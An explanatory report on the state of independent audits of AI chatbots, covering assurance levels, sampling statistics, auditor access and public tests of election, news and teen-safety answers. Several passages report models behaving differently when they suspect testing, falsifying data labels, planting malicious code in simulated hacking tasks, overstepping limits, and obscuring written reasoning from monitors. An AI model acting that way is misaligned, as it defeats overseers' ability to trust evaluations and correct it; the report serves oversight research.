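# Are audits of large AI chatbots standard practice yet, and how long might standardisation take?

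## What counts as an audit, and when a practice is standard

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with a large language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. More than a billion people use them. Chatbot makers publish claims about their products, for instance that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, or that staff tested a new version for dangerous abilities before release. In an audit, an independent party checks such claims, or the systems and practices behind them, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Company accounts, aircraft and food all go through broadly similar outside checks.

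As of December 2026, outsiders often examine a few companies' AI systems, but no regular audit against shared criteria covers the chatbots that most people use.

The broadest existing commitment is a promise to hire an auditor. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). One of the accord's four layers of control is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether a company's safeguards work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty. In early December the six companies agreed to hire that auditor by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors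 to 'monitor model safety'*).

The signatories also left open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai (2026) objects to this gap in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and stands to gain from strict entry rules, but the objection does not depend on that interest. Krywko likewise reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit.

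### Evaluation, red teaming, verification, audit and certification

Much of the confusion about whether chatbots "get audited" comes from five activities with overlapping names. Take Google's Gemini, and suppose that Google states that Gemini will not give usable instructions for making a nerve agent. (The claim is invented, as are the checks on it below.)

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might send Gemini a thousand prepared questions about nerve agents, ask a chemist to grade the replies, and report the share that would actually help someone make one. It remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If Gemini refuses most of the questions, it could be safe, or the questions could just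 contain words that its filters catch. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously, although the effects were small on average.

In red teaming, people play the attacker. They try role play, other languages, or a series of innocent questions whose answers add up to a harmful recipe, and they adapt to what works on Gemini rather than following a fixed list. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety because the result depends on the attackers' skill.

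Verification is narrower because it confirms or refutes one specific claim. If Google says that it ran its nerve-agent test on the same version it released, a verifier could check this by comparing the test logs with the release records. That check would not show whether the test was any good.

An auditor may use all of these methods, but starts from written criteria and ends with a conclusion for others to use. For Gemini, the criteria might be Google's own safety policy and an industry standard. The auditor would repeat a sample of the tests, read the records of the decision to release, interview staff, and sign an opinion on whether Google met the criteria.

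Certification turns such an opinion into a certificate, in which a body attests that a product or company meets a named standard, usually for a set period. Desai gives an example involving AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the insurance start-up AIUC now jointly offer a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a firm's controls over security and data, together with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. A business that saw such a certificate for Gemini would still have to read the standard to learn what Gemini had passed.

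Outside specialist papers, people use these terms loosely. Strictly, a third party is an examiner who is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology applies "third-party assessment" to any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. So when a company announces a third-party assessment, it may mean that outsiders spent two weeks prompting the system or a year working inside the company, and readers can tell which only from the terms of the engagement.

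### The model, the product and the company

Gemini is both a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them, so an auditor has to decide which to examine. The model is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. The chatbot is a product that combines the model with Google's standing instructions, input and output filters, web search, memory and other tools. Google, the company behind both, has rules about who may approve a release, who can copy the weights, and what staff do after an incident.

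A correct finding about one of these can mislead people about another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors, calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways to commit it. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved model but not a riskier internal version. The product may change after the audit even if the model doesn't; Google, for example, could loosen a filter or connect a new tool the following week. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps to fulfil it as an agent, through a long chain of tool calls. And a company may guard its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without the product's safeguards.

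Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit. They would have auditors look at its computing hardware as well, partly because a large unannounced training run would leave traces there. The argument is strong for catastrophic risks, which may come from systems that the public never uses. It is less obviously right for a parent who wants to know how Gemini responds to a distressed teenager. The proposed audits would cover emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm, but answering the parent's question requires examining the product as it runs, because even a well-governed company could release a chatbot that responds badly. By their account, outside assessors at the end of 2025 concentrated on technical systems, often only the model, which met neither need very well.

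### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025.

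They have a stake in auditing. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI models. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose certification scheme is described above (Fortune, 2026). Brundage told Fortune that AVERI is a think tank and is not looking for corporate customers. Their scheme of levels is still the most useful one for comparing audits, because they state what an auditor at each level would miss.

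Audits differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the internals, such as the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access lies somewhere between the two. How much access auditors need depends on the claim they are checking.

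The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion and does not rate the company, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are the authors' rough estimates, which they say carry "very high uncertainty". The dates are their forecasts from January 2026, and all but the first are conditional on investment.

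| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Forecast of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

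At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system, with black-box access somewhat broader than a customer's. The auditor can test several versions of the model, read its written-out reasoning and switch safety filters off. The company also provides an organisation chart, some internal information about the system and written statements, which the auditor takes largely at face value. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It is not enough to find abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the documents, or anything the company chooses to hide. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit in some other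 fields.

At AAL-2, the auditor no longer relies mainly on the company's word. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, full safety documentation and interviews across several departments. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks whether the model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers get. These checks can reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, at least in the areas sampled. But the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden system or a careful fraud.

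At AAL-3, audits last for years and cover everything the company does. Auditors have white-box access to all models, see the training data, monitor systems continuously and may examine any decision or interview anyone relevant. Someone other than the company must pay them. They should catch most concealment, including any major training run the company did not disclose. Deception elaborate enough to corrupt the monitoring itself could still defeat them, as could hardware compromised before it arrived.

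AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies carry out unannounced inspections, test hardware samples for tampering and check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn rewards. These measures are meant to catch a well-resourced party that is determined to cheat, and one proposed use is checking that the United States and China keep to an agreement on baseline safety standards. Cheating could still go undetected if it relied on a new evasion technique or an undiscovered flaw in the cryptography.

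Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their illustrative definition of that group is any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the two highest levels, they so far recommend only research and pilots. AAL-1 gives a fair amount of assurance to someone who thinks AI companies mostly make honest mistakes, but anyone who suspects them of hiding things gets very little before AAL-3.

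### A test of standard practice

None of these definitions settles when auditing has become normal. The yardstick for that is this report's own, and it has five parts. Auditing of chatbots is standard practice when:

1. auditors cover most of the major chatbots, including those whose makers would rather not take part;
2. the audits recur on a schedule;
3. auditors apply shared criteria, so that readers can compare one chatbot with another;
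4. the auditor is independent and has enough access to check the company's claims without taking its word for them;
5. the results are public, and a bad one has consequences.

This test is deliberately demanding. One thorough audit of Gemini would do well on access but fail on recurrence, and a change to the product could make its findings misleading within days or weeks. Without shared criteria, two companies could both announce a clean result after examinations that had almost nothing in common. This is a real possibility because evaluators have mostly worked under custom, confidential contracts.

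Independence is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, because academics and journalists test the public products uninvited, though without inside access. Selection by the company also doesn't disqualify an auditor on its own. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors rely on the audits because of the rules governing that choice.

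Those accounts meet all five conditions. Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google, must publish audited financial statements every year, like nearly every other company on an American stock exchange. It prepares them under accounting principles that its competitors also follow, and its auditor works to the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which also inspects audit firms. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, who may not keep Alphabet's books. The auditor sees contracts, ledgers and bank confirmations that no shareholder sees, and its opinion appears in the annual report. If that opinion were adverse, the Securities and Exchange Commission would not accept the accounts, and a company that cannot file acceptable accounts can lose its listing. This system took decades and several scandals to build. No comparable system lets an outsider look up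 whether Gemini met a common safety standard last year.

Even a practice that meets every criterion can fail badly. Brundage and colleagues treat the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and auditors of frontier AI will have few clients to choose from. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. The gap could easily be wider for chatbots, because a three-week AAL-1 examination and a multiyear investigation can both be called an audit.

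## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

A chatbot's auditor has to draw conclusions from a sample, because no one can work through every possible conversation. People can write anything to a chatbot, at any length and in any language, and each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Chatbots also usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same question can get a safe answer now and a dangerous one an hour later. An accountant who audits Alphabet, by contrast, works from a finite number of transactions and from records that no longer change.

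The product also keeps changing during an audit. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its own tests of a new model, on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October and covered an update to two other models. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. An auditor who began a three-month examination of GPT-6 Astra on launch day would have finished after OpenAI released the successor. OpenAI announced these changes, but a company can also change a chatbot without telling outsiders.

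### What a clean test run can show

Suppose an auditor holds n independent test conversations with a chatbot and sees no failures, such as the chatbot giving usable instructions for a nerve agent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make a result with no failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

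To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day (an assumed round number) would still fail 10,000 times daily.

A chatbot could also fail this test even if its true failure rate were 1 in a million, ten times better than required. It would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one failure in 300,000 conversations. After a single failure, the auditor would need about 474,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

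Running that many conversations is fairly cheap. The blogger Simon Willison gives GPT-6 Astra's launch price for developers as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. At 1,000 tokens each way, 300,000 exchanges would cost about $18,000. Grading them is harder, because human graders would need 10,000 hours at two minutes per exchange, so the auditor would probably use another model as the grader. If that grader caught only half of the failures, finding none in 300,000 exchanges would at best support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 50,000.

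Published tests tend to be much smaller. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the true rate with that prompt could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with the new model. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and none at the highest level of severity. If the monitor missed nothing, the same rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 for misbehaviour at that level.

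All these bounds hold only if the test conversations are independent random draws from real conversations, which they usually aren't. An auditor might write 300 prompts and run each one 1,000 times. If every run of a prompt ends the same way, those 300,000 conversations provide no more information than 300 would, and the upper bound is 1%. The auditor's prompts may also look nothing like the messages of a distressed teenager who has talked to the chatbot every night for months. And attackers search for a conversation that fails, then share it, rather than drawing at random.

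Better data can greatly reduce the number of conversations an auditor needs to check. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the failures the auditor is looking for happen only in those conversations. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is then a rate of 1 in 100 among self-harm conversations, and checking 300 of them without finding a failure is enough to rule out a rate that high. But the 300 must be a random sample of real self-harm conversations, which only the company holds. An auditor with access only to the public product has to guess what users write.

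### The dispute over black-box access

The debate about what auditors need has mostly been about access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internals, auditors can calculate effective attacks instead of guessing at them. They can also study how the model arrives at an answer, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

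Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access does. They also held that black-box results are certain to reflect how a system behaves in practice, a claim that no longer holds up well, for reasons given below. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur left open the question of when auditors need more.

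SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release with some of its safeguards switched off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate filters for biological content rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused. A tester limited to the finished product would have seen only refusals, and would not have learned that the filters accounted for nearly all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

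Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. It would therefore help to know how much each extra degree of access improves an audit, and whether an auditor could get the same result without it.

### Measuring the trade-offs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, dated 25 November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) try to measure what an audit needs. They vary three resources together: access to the model, data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and computing power (the size of the auditor's own analytical model). Their framework has seven steps, shown here with their example of detecting lies.

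1. Choose what the audit should find out, in this case whether a language model's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of success. For lies they use AUROC, the probability that the auditor's tool rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts the answer. It learns from examples with known labels.
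4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try, such as 100 to 3,000 transcripts.
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a bad design does not pass for a lack of resources.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well. If a curve joins a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

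Researchers have to do this in advance because it requires full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, and an auditor in the field has neither. Goyal and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the response to a different input as the real one? | Is the reply a lie? |
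| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |

The classifiers are tiny networks that turn five numbers into a yes-or-no answer. With the least access, a probe uses only that answer. The next level adds the logit, which is the raw score behind the answer. Later levels add the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. For the language models, the levels run from the reply's text to the probabilities of its words and then to the hidden layers.

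Access to the model's internals hardly improved estimates of the fairness gap. More access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs.

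The results for manipulation were the opposite. The researchers simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a similar input from the opposite class. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.7, although that includes the probes with the fewest queries. Beyond roughly 100 queries per model, more data and larger probes helped little.

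The lie-detection test used transcripts in which a hidden instruction told the language model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers but only 0.06 with it. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

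An auditor could therefore make up for most, but not quite all, of the missing access with data. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and just 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with both the layer and all the transcripts. Scores varied widely between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could replace the hidden layers.

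With full access and all the data, probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they give under neutral conditions, the probes were useless, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More training data made performance on new types slightly worse in most cases, as did more access for some types of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so the score on new types is the one to expect in a real audit.

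### What carries over to commercial chatbots

We can learn little about ChatGPT or Gemini from the exact numbers for fairness and manipulation. The classifiers have only five inputs and three small hidden layers, and the researchers generated the data artificially. They also trained their probes on more than a thousand sister models with known answers, which no auditor of a commercial chatbot will have. The reasons behind the results apply better to chatbots. With either a tiny classifier or a chatbot, an auditor can estimate an average of outputs from the outputs alone, but can't tell from a single plausible answer whether somebody swapped it.

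The four language models are much closer to commercial chatbots. They are chat models with tens of billions of parameters, though they are older than current commercial models and were studied without the filters, search and memory of a finished product. Their developers publish the weights, so the researchers could examine any layer. Outsiders cannot check whether Gemini would behave more like Mistral or more like Gemma, and an access rule based on one of those two could be badly wrong for the other. The study also covers only one audit question at this scale, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the same patterns hold for other questions.

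Even so, the results make it hard to defend a general answer to the black-box question. If Google claims that Gemini rates men's and women's job applications alike, an auditor could probably check this with a large number of queries and no access to the model's internals. But extra queries may not help an auditor find out whether the company is being honest with them. (The auditor of a public chatbot could also sign up as an ordinary customer and compare the answers, an option that was not available in the probes.) Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on auditing specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. They also see room for bargaining when a company refuses to open its model. The danger is that a company will offer plenty of free queries for the questions that queries cannot answer.

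The new results do not refute Casper and colleagues, because much of the case for white-box access rests on methods that Goyal and colleagues did not test, such as altering the weights, fine-tuning and reading company documents. Their probes used only readings from inside the models. The 2026 paper adds evidence that this more limited access provides some of the benefit. For the lies that the probes had been trained to recognise, readings from one layer worked nearly as well as readings from all of them, and a company might agree to share one layer more readily than its weights.

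### When a model recognises the test

The calculations so far hold only if a chatbot behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. Developers now regularly find signs in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, that this may be false. The reasoning may include a remark that the situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such remarks appeared often in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than a year ago, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

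OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", according to the system card summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo had found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

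In the sampling example, suppose the model recognises half of the test conversations and always behaves well in those. A clean run of 300,000 then contains only 150,000 informative conversations, and the upper bound doubles to 1 in 50,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of conversations will help. The auditor can't tell which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, points out that GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of awareness could be higher than the measured one.

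Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some of them the model planted malicious code in outside software projects. In its reasoning, the model often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute noted that if the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. It added that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

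OpenAI says that evaluators can treat a test as contaminated, as if the model had seen it in training, if the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming. But a result can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested. In the replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%. That is decent evidence of a real improvement, at least on coding tasks and to the extent that the models voice their suspicions.

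More realistic tests are an obvious remedy. OpenAI tried this in the replay, which started from real tasks and simulated the software tools' replies. When a judge model had to pick the genuine transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Suspicion still appeared in GPT-6 Astra's output in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. An outside auditor would need the company's records of real use to build tests this realistic.

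Auditors also need to see a model's reasoning to notice awareness at all. Apollo had to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the more recent predecessor. But even visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. In tests that told models to write their reasoning in an unnatural way, such as without certain keywords, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases at a given length, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As an alternative, OpenAI is investigating how to monitor a model's activations directly. To do the same, an outside auditor would need white-box access and detectors that handle unfamiliar kinds of deception better than the probes of Goyal and colleagues did.

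## What outsiders can test through the public product

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions and keep the answers. Researchers, broadcasters and consumer groups put the same questions to several chatbots, grade the answers and publish the results, and they don't need the companies' permission. These are black-box evaluations, not audits in the strict sense, but they test the finished product, including its filters and search tools, and can cover companies that would never invite an assessor in.

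### How a public test works

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots on voting information in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by the institute's researchers de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), describes each step in enough detail to show where such tests are strong or weak.

For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 neutral questions that a voter might ask, after consulting current and former election officials, and five leading questions built around false or disputed claims. They asked each question in English and Spanish, which gave 400 answers per chatbot. They picked the states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were before the courts, so the error rates probably overstate the national average. Companies often object to the choice of questions. After NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard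 tested how chatbots handle foreign propaganda, Google called their queries "rare" and unrepresentative, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That objection is fair when an error rate is presented as typical, but it matters less when a rare question has serious consequences.

Testers must also choose between typing questions into the app or website, as customers do, and sending them automatically through the developer interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The institute used APIs for five chatbots and typed questions to Meta's by hand, because Meta offered no comparable API. Using an API is much faster, but it may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer product. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted that Anthropic had announced a pop-up in 2024 that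 would send Claude users with election questions to a voting-information site. Testers who collect answers through an API would not see that pop-up.

Because chatbots vary their answers, testers should ask each question several times. The institute asked each one once, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the differences are only indicative. With 150 neutral English questions per chatbot, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about eight points, even if every answer is independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 89% accurate and complete answers, was therefore clearly ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. But the gaps between Sonnet and xAI's Grok at 66% or Meta's Muse Spark at 61% are too small to show which is better. Fortune (2025) reported that MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign and collected more than 16 million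 answers.

Grading can change the headline result more than any other step. The institute's researchers compiled correct answers from official sources, used a language model to flag possible errors, and had seven analysts grade the answers. The analysts found fault with 29% of the English answers to neutral questions. About 12% were outdated or wrong, including two in which Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day, and another 16% were incomplete. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12% as potentially misleading to a meaningful degree. That looks too low by their own grading rules, which define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. The company Forum AI found an even wider gap in May 2026. In its test, 90% of four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual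 error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Finally, careful testers show the company their findings and publish its reply. The company can point out a mistake in the method, and it sometimes says what it did next. In the propaganda test, Google argued that many of the "failed" answers had offered useful context and links, and added that some answers had since changed. If a company corrects only the answers that testers publish, repeating the same questions will overstate how much the chatbot has improved for customers. Testers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret.

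### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Before the midterm elections, States United's *AI and Elections* also tested ChatGPT and Google AI with common voter questions. The answers were incomplete and inconsistent, although AI platforms were becoming more accurate. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, too, incomplete answers were more common than wrong or outdated ones.

Public tests can also check whether a company keeps a promise. In January 2024 OpenAI pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org. Proof News collected answers from GPT-4 and found that none mentioned the site. Some also misrepresented voting processes, such as by leaving out ways to vote. The result counts against OpenAI only if ChatGPT gave ordinary users similar answers.

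Anthropic had also run its own election tests, with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and reported that Sonnet 4.6 triggered a web search 95% of the time. In the institute's June test, with search enabled, the same model gave an accurate and complete answer to only 64% of the neutral English questions. These figures don't contradict each other, because the questions differed and the institute reached Sonnet through an API that may lack Claude's election safeguards. But a chatbot can search the web and still omit a deadline, and Anthropic's figure doesn't measure such omissions.

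The institute's results are from mid-June, and voters in November may have seen different answers, since both election rules and chatbots can change in the meantime. On 20 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was now drawing on voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The June score for GPT-5.5 doesn't measure how well that works.

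### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes one of the largest public tests. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to test the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked the assistants 30 core questions that had come from audiences, such as why the United States bombed Yemen. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context.

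They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of that difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had a significant problem in 72% of its answers. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

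The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible, which few people would add and which may have raised the number of sourcing faults. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because chatbots may draw readers away from their sites and because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But a journalist at Radio France is unusually well placed to notice that Gemini has presented a satirical Radio France segment as serious reporting.

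The BBC had run an earlier round, so its results could be compared over time. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, the EBU reports. The project team had adapted the method between rounds and used free versions throughout for the first time, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller. All of these answers are now about 18 months old and come from models that the companies have since replaced. The EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

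### Teenagers and people in distress

In some of the most consequential public tests, researchers pose as vulnerable users. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate invented three 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts as each of them, on self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that about half of the resulting advice was harmful. Prepared prompts make a test easy to repeat, but real conversations with distressed teenagers are longer and less predictable. A later test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, covered by Futurism, suggests that these differences matter. The chatbots did fairly well in very short exchanges with explicit statements, but the researchers judged them unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

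On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family-media nonprofit Common Sense Media, had just finished a full round of teen tests on ChatGPT. This gave it an unusually good opportunity to compare the product before and after the change. It repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, after checking that they had the new mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October and based on more than 4,000 prompts, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

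ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. Accounts that testers registered as adults never switched to the teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Two days later, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described a similar weakness across chatbots, which were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help.

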